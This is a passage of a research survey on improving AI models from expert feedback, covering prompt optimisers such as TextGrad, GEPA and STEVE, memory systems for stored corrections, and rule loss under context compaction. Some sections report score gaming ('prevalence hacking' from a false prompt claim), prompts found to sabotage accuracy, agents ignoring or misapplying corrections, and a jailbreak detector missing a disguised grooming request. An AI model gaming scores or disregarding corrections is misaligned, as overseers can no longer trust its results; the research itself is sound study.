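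Some of the criticism was poor. In one case, the model had to judge whether a message was an attempt to break through an AI system's protections, and it missed a request for child-grooming techniques disguised as a school project. The critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on such attacks, and the edited prompt had the model check for child grooming instead. Scoring the candidates on other cases is meant to filter out edits like this.

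*TextGrad* (2024) extended the method to systems in which several steps depend on one another. In ordinary training, backpropagation works backwards from the final error to find how much each earlier part contributed. TextGrad does something similar in words, using a model that starts from a comment on the final output and writes feedback for each part that fed into it, then for the parts that fed into those. Suppose one model summarises a child's record but leaves out a kidney result, and another uses the summary to state a dose. If the paediatrician objected to the dose, TextGrad would use that objection to criticise the summary for the omission, and then to criticise the instructions for writing summaries.

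A wrong criticism near the start of this chain can cause errors in every later step, and TextGrad has no built-in check for wrong criticisms. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check that breaks the reasoning into steps, generates alternative versions and takes a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.4%, and the check took about six model calls on average. Because all the votes come from models, the check can still miss errors that the models share.

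### Does written criticism work like a gradient?

The comparison with gradients makes predictions that researchers can test. If s is the system prompt, y the answer and L a measure of how bad the answer is, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of the prompt on the error:

dL/ds = dL/dy × dy/ds

The textual version replaces each factor with a question to a model, one about how the answer should change and one about how the prompt should change to produce that answer. If the replies behaved like gradients, training on wrong answer keys should make a prompt worse, and training for a long time on a few examples should make it fit those examples at the expense of others.

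*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operators. In the basic version, an answer key supplied the feedback rather than a person. In some runs the researchers replaced every correct answer in the 30 training questions with a wrong one, and the resulting prompts did not do significantly worse in any comparison. When the optimiser ran for 100 steps instead of ten, accuracy on the training questions levelled off early, with no sign of overfitting. Even after 100 steps on wrong answers, the model had not learned to give them. Rewriting the prompt in a single step, without the separate "gradient" questions, worked about as well in all but one set-up.

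The researchers repeated the simplest version, which accepts every new prompt without scoring it, 30 times per condition, enough for a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. They repeated the version that scores several candidates only five times, which gave a 12% chance. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether wrong labels harm an optimiser that selects among candidates, as most do. In one exploratory test, though, wrong answers in the scoring set lowered accuracy on the arithmetic. In the simplest version, leaving the answers out altogether also hurt performance on the logic puzzles.

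Melcer and colleagues think these programs mostly find general instructions, such as to reason step by step, to be concise enough to stay within a length limit or to avoid giving up early, and rarely learn anything from a particular question. One of their best prompts for the logic puzzles included the false claim that every puzzle had a definite answer, when some leave a character's honesty undetermined. The claim came from a model acting as critic, which had itself got one of the puzzles wrong. It still raised the score, because the model answering the puzzles said "unknown" far too often. The researchers call this "prevalence hacking", since it improves results on common cases but worsens them on rare ones. If nearly all the children in a hospital's test questions had healthy kidneys, a prompt that discouraged kidney checks might score well for the same reason.

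Trying several candidates also helped. In a follow-up on the logic puzzles, the program did better when it wrote five candidates and kept the best one, if it scored higher than the old prompt, than when it accepted every new prompt without scoring it. Writing one candidate and keeping it only if it scored higher was not significantly better than accepting every new prompt. This suggests that the program works largely because a capable model writes sensible prompts and the scoring picks out a good one.

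Anyone who optimises a prompt from expert comments can check whether their content matters by running the program again with the comments attached to the wrong answers. If the score rises just as much, the expert's knowledge did not cause the improvement. The content may matter more in the dosing case than it did in these experiments, because a rule about kidneys applies to many questions, whereas the answer to one science question is little help with the next.

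### GEPA

A list of wrong answers leaves out much of what happened on the way to them. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, uses the whole trace of a run. The trace includes the model's reasoning, any searches it made and what they returned. GEPA adds the text that the scoring program produced, such as an error message or a list of unmet criteria. Each round has five steps:

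1. The program picks a prompt from a pool of candidates.
2. It runs the prompt on a small batch of cases and collects traces, scores and written feedback.
3. A model reads all this, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and rewrites the prompt. If the system has several prompts, it rewrites one per round, in turn.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same batch and discards it unless the score has improved.
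5. It scores a surviving prompt on a larger separate set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

GEPA sometimes develops a prompt with a lower average score, because always developing the one with the best average can leave a better approach unexplored. Suppose, again with invented results, that prompt A succeeds on cases 1, 2 and 3, prompt B on cases 1 and 2, and prompt C only on case 4, which concerns a premature baby. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every case and better on one. It keeps C, despite its poor average, because no other prompt handles case 4. It then picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of cases on which each is best. This selection method, the "Pareto" part of GEPA's name, raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points, compared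 with 6.1 when the program always developed the top prompt and 5.1 with a beam search.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system) per task.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
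| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
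| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outperformed GRPO, which learns from scores alone, on five of the six tasks. It needed far fewer rollouts, and used most of them to score candidates rather than to learn from them. Its largest gain came where the starting prompt gave the least guidance. For HotpotQA, the starting instruction for the second of two searches was only to produce a query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version explained the purpose of the second search. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

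On the mathematics tasks, where the starting prompt probably left out less, GEPA lost one comparison and won the other by 0.7 points. GRPO might also have done better with more rollouts, since Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands. The results support using GEPA when runs are expensive and the task needs explaining, but they don't show that prompts can generally replace training.

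GEPA also did better than other prompt optimisers. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1. Prompts written for the weaker Qwen model, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0, which suggests that much of their content explained the task rather than exploiting the quirks of one model. Later systems, including MANANA, use optimisers like these as baselines.

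### Correct answers and the danger of repeated fixing

If the program learns only from errors, its feedback does nothing to protect what already works. In one run in *STEVE*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised a prompt using cases it had failed on. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after 12 steps. By then the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens of special procedures, which got in the way on simple questions. This kind of growth is one reason to keep lessons in an external memory rather than in the prompt.

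STEVE guards against this with a collection of cases that the original prompt handled correctly. In each round it tests every candidate on the current hard cases and on 20 cases drawn from that collection. It then computes

score = improvement on hard cases − λ × loss on the preserved cases

and accepts the best candidate only if its score is above zero. The penalty λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, so later edits face a stricter test. This automates the regression test that a careful expert would run by hand.

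Xu and colleagues also report that feedback on correct answers harms prompts. In their most striking example, an update based on a correct answer cut accuracy from 74.1% to 38.5%. The effect was much milder in their broader comparison, where prompts updated using only correct answers scored 76.5%, 86.8% and 76.1% on three tasks, against 76.3%, 88.7% and 77.9% for the starting prompt. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), by contrast, describes a method that draws "positive gradients" from correct examples.

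An expert's praise may still be useful despite these results. In STEVE, a model had to think of improvements to an answer that was already right, without being told what was good about it. A paediatrician who praises the question about a child's weight supplies that information.

The gains persisted with newer models but depended heavily on the task. With GPT-5.4 Mini answering and GPT-5.4 writing the feedback, the scores were:

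| Task | Starting prompt | ProTeGi | TextGrad | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects (hard version) | 18.0 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Recognising geometric shapes (hard version) | 24.0 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 44.0 |
| School mathematics | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Data-science programming | 27.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

The decline after 12 steps seems to conflict with the finding by Melcer and colleagues that 100 steps did no harm, but the set-ups differed in at least two ways. STEVE's run concentrated on failures, while Melcer's optimiser saw all the training questions. The main STEVE experiments also used a much older model, GPT-3.5, to answer. Overfitting is therefore not certain, but it is a risk to test for.

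### Training a model to write prompts

An optimiser can only be as good as the model that writes its prompts. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, therefore trained the writer. Their method changes the weights of a small model with 9 billion weights, while the model that answers the questions stays frozen. The writer reads ten attempts, each marked right or wrong by a program, and produces one prompt for the whole task. Its reward in training is the accuracy that the prompt achieves. The researchers trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks, and all the prompts in this table were for the model gpt-oss-20b:

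| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata (puzzles) | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | PlanBench (planning) | JustLogic (logic, not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 51.6% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 53.0–54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8% | 23.0% | 43.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4% | 22.2% | 58.1% | 55.4% |

RLPE's small writer also beat GEPA and TextGrad on the first two benchmarks, although both used GPT-5.6 Sol. GEPA, which could test its prompts on the new task, did best on JustLogic, with 65.5%. RLPE's prompts also suited some models better than others. On Enigmata, they raised the accuracy of the larger gpt-oss-120b by 12.3 points on average but lowered that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 1.7.

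One example prompt from RLPE fits Melcer and colleagues' explanation. It forbids guessing, requires the model to write out every step, fixes the format of the last line and ends with "Assume every problem is solvable." It contains no subject knowledge. When writers revised their own prompts after seeing new results, almost all gained less than three points. These small gains, like ProTeGi's early peak, suggest that most of the benefit comes in the first rounds. An expert's time may therefore be better spent on new kinds of cases than on more rounds with the same ones.

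### Overfitting to a few expert cases

A prompt overfits when it works better on the cases used to write or choose it than on new ones. This can happen even if no edit mentions a particular case. Suppose 20 candidate prompts each produce acceptable answers 70% of the time, and a program scores them on ten cases. The chance that a given prompt gets at least nine right is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96. The program would then report at least 90% accuracy for a prompt whose true accuracy is 70%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of cases.

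Experts often supply very few cases. In *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases*, Rao, Jalalypour and colleagues (2026) had seven annotated papers on molecular glues, drugs that make a cell destroy a disease-causing protein. GPT-5 had to extract every measurement together with the compound, the protein and the experimental conditions. Two annotators checked each of the 98 records in the expert set. GPT-5 then compared its output with the experts' answers, wrote a critique diagnosing its errors, and revised the prompt.

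The team's optimiser, CAPO, guards against overfitting in two ways. It learns from six papers, tests the prompt on the seventh, and repeats this until each paper has served as the test (leave-one-out validation). It also limits each revision to adding or changing at most two sentences, which must state general principles and name nothing specific to one paper. The resulting rules included matching each value in a table to the compound and cell line in the same row, and keeping signs such as "<" and ">".

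| Prompt | Precision (share of extracted records that were right) | Recall (share of true records found) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 0.785 | 0.520 | 0.626 |
| GEPA | 0.976 | 0.847 | 0.907 |
| CAPO | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.980 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The comparison doesn't show how much the two-sentence limit contributed, because CAPO and GEPA differ in other ways too. GEPA's results also varied widely between papers, so its lower score may come mostly from one or two papers.

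Rao and colleagues warn that CAPO's result may be optimistic, because they chose the final prompt by its scores on the same seven papers. They also corrected about 5% of the expert records after the model's output exposed mistakes. Better evidence comes from 15 papers on a related type of drug that were not used in the optimisation. On these, the prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 under strict matching, with only the drug's name changed. The model probably did learn something specific from the expert labels here, since the rules describe how to read these papers.

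A prompt's performance can also depend too much on its exact wording. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that lower performance. Adding trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The model mostly ended its answers with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, penalise this kind of fragility. Their optimiser has a model paraphrase each prompt three times and measures the flip rate, the share of answers that change. It then maximises

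J = 0.5 × accuracy − 0.5 × flip rate

The team tested this with three models on three tasks: judging whether a patient's chart supports a request, judging whether an answer about a chart is correct, and finding the type of multiple sclerosis in a doctor's notes. The labels for the two chart tasks came from clinicians' judgements, and those for the third came from structured records with expert review. Adding the penalty lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, compared with optimising accuracy alone.

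It also lowered accuracy in seven of them. In the most extreme case, Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate on chart requests fell from 30.9% to 3.6% while its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 52.7%. J rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which counts as an improvement under the formula, but a hospital might not accept the loss of accuracy. A prompt that made the model answer "no" every time would have a flip rate of zero. It is therefore safer to combine the penalty with a minimum accuracy than to let a lower flip rate make up for lost accuracy. Each run used only 50 examples, apparently the same ones that guided the revisions, so these figures need confirmation on new cases.

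### Where the expert comes in

In principle an expert could take part at four points in the loop, but automatic substitutes are common at all of them.

| Point in the loop | What an expert could do | What happened in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising errors | Explain what was wrong and why | Models wrote the critiques for Pryzant and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues |
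| Labelling cases | Supply or judge the right answers | Annotators did this for Rao and colleagues, and clinicians for much of the data of Kolbeinsson and colleagues |
| Choosing between prompts | Compare the answers they produce | Automatic scores decided |
| Approving edits | Read a new prompt before anyone uses it | The optimisers accepted edits by score |

Experts could supply more of the feedback with little change to the programs. Agrawal and colleagues note that GEPA can use human graders' written explanations alongside the traces, although their benchmark experiments took feedback from scoring functions. Pryzant and colleagues say that their scoring function "could be anything, even a text comment from a user", but they used GPT. PrefPO, an earlier tool by the team behind RLPE, revises prompts using preferences between pairs of outputs, which experts can give quickly. Kolbeinsson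 and colleagues report that annotators at the company Century Health correct the output of a working clinical system, and that these corrections lead to new prompts. The company now flags unstable prompts for extra review before using them.

An older experiment suggests what may be lost in the substitution. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to criticise the answers of a frozen GPT-3. The critic first imitated existing critiques, then learned by reinforcement learning, rewarded according to how closely GPT-3's revised answer matched a reference. It corrected single answers rather than a standing prompt, but the researchers compared its critiques directly with ones written by people. The scores below measure word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

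| Source of the critique | Plans for everyday tasks | Summaries of stories |
|---|---|---|
| None, only "Improve the answer" | 15.8 | 54.3 |
| Trained critic | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| People | 40.7 | 58.3 |

People's critiques helped much more, especially with the plans, partly because they often supplied the answer by suggesting the missing step. A domain expert's comment would often do the same. The people were not domain experts, and today's models write far better criticism than the small critic of 2023. But the main experiments on GEPA, STEVE and RLPE did not compare a model's criticism with an expert's, so they don't show how much of this gap remains.

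Experts with little time should probably spend it approving edits, because they then read one prompt rather than hundreds of answers. They can also catch mistakes that improve a score. For example, anyone who knew the logic puzzles could have seen that the instruction never to accept "unknown" was wrong, even though it raised the model's accuracy.

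## How are corrections remembered and applied in later sessions?

A prompt optimiser combines many corrections into one text that every conversation loads. An external memory loads only the notes that seem relevant, so the software must identify which earlier corrections apply to a new question.

Without such a memory, the paediatrician has to repeat herself. The comment she made on Monday about kidney function is missing from Tuesday's context, because the software builds that context from only the system prompt and the new question.

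### Capture, store, retrieve, insert

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, divide the work of a memory system into four steps.

1. **Capture.** The software picks the correction out of the conversation. This can be hard, because people often correct a model in passing, with a remark like "Oh, and include the USD symbol".
2. **Store.** It writes the correction down, ideally with the name of the person who made it, the date and the conditions under which it applies.
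3. **Retrieve.** When a new question arrives, it searches the store for notes that bear on it.
4. **Insert.** It puts those notes into the model's context, at the start or at a later point in the work.

Capture includes deciding how long a correction should last. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, sorts corrections by whether they apply to the current task only, in particular circumstances or in the long term, and it creates no lasting note for the first kind. If the paediatrician says "keep it short, I'm with a patient", the system should forget it by the next day, but it should keep her kidney rule. If any of the four steps goes wrong, the model states a dose without asking about the kidneys, so she can't tell which step failed.

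### Why similarity search misses some rules

Most memory systems retrieve notes by similarity. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. For a question q and a note n, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The software ranks all notes by this number and inserts the first few. Many systems combine the ranking with a keyword search. Vahdat and Vaezipoor score each note 1/(60 + its rank) in each of the two lists and add the scores, so a note ranked first in one list and third in the other gets 1/61 + 1/63 ≈ 0.032.

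This works well for notes about a topic. A note saying that amoxicillin suspension comes in several strengths will rank high when a parent asks about amoxicillin. The rule "Give every dose in millilitres as well as milligrams" applies to the same question but has little in common with its wording, so notes on ear infections may outrank it and keep it off the list. Vahdat and Vaezipoor therefore label each rule as concerning format or content when they store it, and insert format rules without searching for them. The search may also miss the kidney rule, because a parent asking about an ear infection is unlikely to mention kidneys.

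Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured how many applicable rules such searches miss. They mixed 33 passages of a shop's customer-service policy with 1,000 unrelated scientific documents and wrote 50 queries, each with about 12 applicable rules. Embedding search returned 67% of the applicable rules in its first 20 results, and keyword search returned 43%. When the researchers tagged rules by topic and inserted every rule whose tags matched the query, they included 96% of the applicable rules. That result follows largely from the design, because the same tags determined which rules counted as applicable. It shows what good tags could achieve, but the rules still have to be tagged.

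### Decision Context: delivering a rule at the step where it applies

Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested five versions of their memory system on 71 scenarios. In each, Claude Opus 4.7 acted as an agent (a model that can call other programs, known as tools) doing the work of a financial analyst or a customer-support worker. The stored corrections came from a session about one company and the test was about another, so repeating an old answer would not help. They measured compliance, the weighted share of a checklist that the agent's output satisfied, averaged over five runs.

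| Version | What it added | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | | 10% |
| Naive retrieval | Cuts records of past sessions into pieces and inserts similar ones | 55% |
| Annotated pieces | Labels that show, for example, where a user corrected the agent | 63% |
| Linked records | Links between people, subjects and successive corrections, plus a search after each tool call | 70% |
| Self-assessment | Rules that a model writes after reading the agent's failed tool calls | 82% |
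| Compiled rules | Corrections rewritten as conditional rules and inserted where they apply | 95% |

Linking the records helped most when a correction was old or buried among others. In the scenario with 100 corrections, naive retrieval scored 0% and linked records scored 80%. Self-assessment added 12 points, but about 11 of them came from the ten scenarios about learning from the agent's own errors that nobody had corrected, so it did very little for corrections made by people.

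The last version matters most for expert feedback. A model rewrites each correction as a direct instruction and identifies the point where it would have prevented the mistake. As the agent works, the software compares its progress with these trigger points and inserts a rule when one matches. In the dosing case, the software could insert the kidney rule when the agent looks up the drug and finds that the kidneys clear it. This version inserted an average of 159 tokens per question, compared with 1,705 for naive retrieval. The 13-point gain can't be attributed to any one change, because the researchers added the rewriting, the trigger points, a way of settling conflicts and new places for insertion all at once.

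Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule left scores unchanged or slightly lower. Vahdat and Vaezipoor think the model sometimes overrides a rule after evaluating its reason. Whoever writes the kidney rule still needs the paediatrician's reason to decide which cases the rule covers. The reason might also help the model with unusual patients, but only three of the 71 scenarios involved exceptions.

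The 95% needs a caveat because the researchers wrote the corrections, scenarios, checklists and all five systems, and GPT-4 did most of the judging. They also adapted two of the rival systems. The ranking of the five versions is more trustworthy than the final figure, and it stayed consistent when they repeated the test with five other models.

Forgetting explains only some of the failures to follow corrections. In 54 scenarios, the researchers left the original conversation in the context, and even with the corrections there, compliance was 69%. Adding the compiled rules raised it to 90%.

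### Learning on the Job: verdicts and full corrections

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) compared two amounts of feedback. An agent handled 97 banking requests from a customer played by GPT-5.2, and could search about 700 policy documents. A task counted as solved if the bank's database ended in the right state. The agent attempted every task four times. After each attempt it was told whether it had succeeded, and in one of the two conditions it was also given the full sequence of correct actions if it had failed. It then wrote a note in "when this happens, do that" form, which it could search for later. A program supplied all the feedback from the benchmark's answer key, so a "correction" here is a complete solution with no explanation from an expert.

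| Share of attempts that succeeded | No notes | Notes from verdicts | Notes from corrections | The other model's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

Without notes, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only five with verdicts. Sonnet 5 solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had previously failed. The notes also helped when one model used another's. Mistral, the weaker model, gained more from borrowed notes, mainly because Sonnet 5 had solved many more of the tasks that Mistral could not.

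Most of this improvement is recall of tasks the agent had already seen. The agent tried all 97 tasks once before repeating any, so when it first reached the later tasks, its store already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons helped with new tasks, first attempts should have improved. With corrections, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, compared with 6 without notes, and Sonnet solved 26, compared with 22. Chance could easily produce these differences. By the fourth attempt, the totals with corrections had risen to 23 for Mistral and 48 for Sonnet. Borrowed notes came from the same 97 tasks, so they didn't test whether lessons help with new tasks either.

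Tablan and colleagues reply that the customer's words varied, so the agent had to recognise the situation each time rather than simply look up answers. They suggest that lessons did not carry over to other tasks because most tasks depend on their own rule. That is plausible, but this benchmark can't show whether a broader rule, such as the one about kidneys, would carry over.

Mistral never solved 62 of the 84 tasks, even though it was shown the correct actions after every failed attempt. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time with notes from corrections and 88% of the time with notes from verdicts. The study ran each condition once. All three authors work for The Memory Company, whose product Spark stored the notes, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

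### TellOnce: checking whether the agent obeyed

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 142 cases of real corrections from one person's sessions with programming agents to build 19 new tasks. The tasks had 29 checks on preferences such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of the preferences with no rules and 42.5% with Mem0, a widely used memory system. They met 55.0% with all the rules written into the context and 54.0% with only the relevant ones, so they missed nearly half the preferences even when they had the right rules. Rules with explicit conditions and a check on the result raised the figure to 70.1%.

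The TellOnce system automates this last approach. It decides whether a remark expresses a lasting requirement. If so, it records its scope and exceptions and compares the requirement with existing rules, which it may revise or replace. Where possible, it prepares a check for violations and tests it on invented examples before using it. In later tasks, it shows the agent the rules that apply, examines the agent's actions and draft, and requests up to three revisions if it finds a violation.

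In the main experiment, models played three users with fixed preferences and corrected the agent during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the agent's memory and tested it on new tasks without further correction. In ClawArena, agents work with a changing set of files, while the MemoryArena tasks are about group travel. PGMem performed best among the rival systems.

| Share of answers that violated a preference | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
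|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

This is better evidence of carry-over than the banking study, because the test tasks were new. But the preferences were the same ones the simulated users had taught, and following them barely changed how well the agents did the tasks. In a separate programming test, where the feedback was about the quality of the work, notes from 60 earlier tasks raised the first version's score on new tasks by less than two points.

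Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated users with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real sessions. The simulator spoke up at 95% of the moments when the researcher had made a correction and stayed silent at 94% of the others, but it identified the preference behind the researcher's correction only 67% of the time. The researchers were correcting agents on their own work, so the comparison gives little evidence about how well a model could stand in for a doctor. GPT-6 Luna played the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final answers. An answer that passed the check was therefore more likely to pass the scoring, which may exaggerate the benefit of checking.

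TellOnce selected rules less accurately as they accumulated. It found 93% of the rules that applied to a task when the store held 47 rules, but only 80% when it held 497. The share of selected rules that applied also fell, from 85% to 70%, which increases the risk of applying a rule outside its scope.

### What Databricks reports

The data company Databricks sells an assistant that uses a customer's documents to answer questions and stores experts' comments on its answers. InfoQ (2025) lists this use of expert feedback among the main innovations in the company's Agent Bricks platform. In one example from Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, the assistant recommends a date function that the PostgreSQL database lacks, and an expert comments that answers should work in PostgreSQL. When someone later asks a different question about dates, the assistant retrieves the comment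 and uses it both to search the documents and to write the answer.

With up to 32 comments, the share of answers that met the experts' expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80% on questions the assistant had not seen. Agreement with reference answers improved by 12 percentage points. These gains suggest that a few comments can improve many answers when the same expectation applies to many questions. But the company wrote the comments from a list of expectations it had already defined, and language models judged the answers. The company gives neither the number of test questions nor a margin of error, and it compares its product with unnamed competitors that received no feedback. The result therefore shows that the assistant can learn predefined expectations from short comments, but not how well it would learn from experts who comment as they work.

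### How stored rules decay

An agent can lose a rule in the middle of a session, because when a long session fills the context, the software replaces the history with a summary (called compaction). Zerhoudi and colleagues took instruction files from 20 software projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress them with Claude Code's own summarising prompt. The summaries kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five. Before counting, they cut off any summary that exceeded the length limit, which may explain part of the loss.

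Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summaries lose some types of instruction more often than others. They had models extract 269 user instructions from 44 real programming sessions and check which ones reached the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarising model keeps the information needed to continue the task, but not necessarily the information needed to continue it correctly. The kidney rule is an instruction about how to work, so it is one of the types that are lost more often.

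Repeating a lost item helps only briefly. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), facts that accidentally returned to the context were lost again after about one more round of summarising. Pinning works better. The software keeps the rules out of the summary and copies them word for word into each new context. In *Governance Decay* (2026), violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of summarising, but pinning kept them at 0% with every summarising method tested. However, the software can only pin rules it recognises. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini identified every safety rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as a patient's penicillin allergy. A rule is therefore more likely to last if the expert words it as an instruction.

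A rule can also stay in memory after it has stopped being right. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six notes from earlier work, one of which forbade a business decision. A newer record had withdrawn the ban, and the agents could look up the sources of only two notes. In the main experiment, they checked the ban's source about one time in five and followed the outdated ban in 77% of cases. When the software showed them the newer record, they followed it in 145 of 150 cases. In a follow-up, adding one sentence that told agents to check notes that limit their options removed most of the errors. The scenarios were artificial and the study has a single author, but the same problem could plausibly occur in medicine, where guidelines change and old notes may still present a withdrawn prohibition as fact.

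Outdated notes can be worse than none. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on users who reversed their preferences. After a full reversal, agents that kept every note succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 84% for agents with no memory, which had only the user's latest feedback. Agents that replaced older notes with the newest one did better than those that kept every note, but still worse than those with no memory. Telling the model that a note is out of date may not be enough either. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 expert-validated conflicts and found that they could recognise an outdated memory and still fail to act on the new information.

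Software that replaces old notes may change the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce's updating step on 16 real corrections, and it chose both the right change and the right rule in 13. Most of the errors occurred when several stored rules resembled one another, as a hospital's dosing rules would. In *StaleBench* (2026), an editing method called ERASE corrected the outdated fact but, with a smaller model, also altered a neighbouring one. Marking an old note as invalid preserves it, but the search must then take the mark into account. Graphiti, another memory system in the same study, adds such marks when it stores new information, but its default search ignores them.

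## How fully do models act on feedback that is correct?

A note in the context helps only if the model acts on it. In the TellOnce experiments, agents with exactly the right rules in their context still missed nearly half of one user's preferences. Suppose the paediatrician explains that the model must ask about kidney function before it states a dose, and the next answer states a dose without asking. If her comment was vague, incomplete or wrong, she can reword it. If it was clear and correct but the model failed to act on it, the hospital may need a different model, or a program that blocks such answers.

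In everyday use, the two causes are hard to tell apart. Researchers separate them by making the feedback as good as they can, usually with an answer key or an exact checker, and counting the mistakes that remain. None of the studies below had domain experts read a model's answers and comment on them, so the results show how well models use good feedback but don't measure how often experts provide it.

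### An early test with offensive words

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used about the simplest feedback possible. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, and the model had to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly. They tested four sizes each of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions.

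| Estimated number of weights | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The request was complete and unambiguous, so these failures were due to the models. Smaller models rarely followed it, and even the largest failed more than 60% of the time.

The researchers then wrote their own comments on InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. The largest InstructGPT model produced 20 revisions of each summary, and software picked the one closest in meaning to the comment. Of the chosen revisions, 72% reflected at least one point from the comment, compared with 15% of revisions written without it. The models of 2022 could therefore use people's feedback, but this test required them to act on only one point. A paediatrician who mentions both kidney function and an allergy needs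 the model to act on both.

### Ten rounds with an answer key

Three years later, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (*Feedback Friction*, 2025) tested whether much stronger models make full use of good feedback. They found that models often fail to correct an answer even when the feedback is accurate and clear, and named this failure feedback friction.

In their experiments, a model called the solver answered a question. If the answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the comments on them in its context. This went on for up to ten rounds. The feedback came in three grades:

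| Grade | What the solver read | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A statement that the answer was wrong | A program |
| Self-written reflection | An account of which step was wrong and how to proceed | The solver itself, with the answer key in view |
| Reflection from another model | The same kind of account | GPT-4.1 mini, with the answer key in view |

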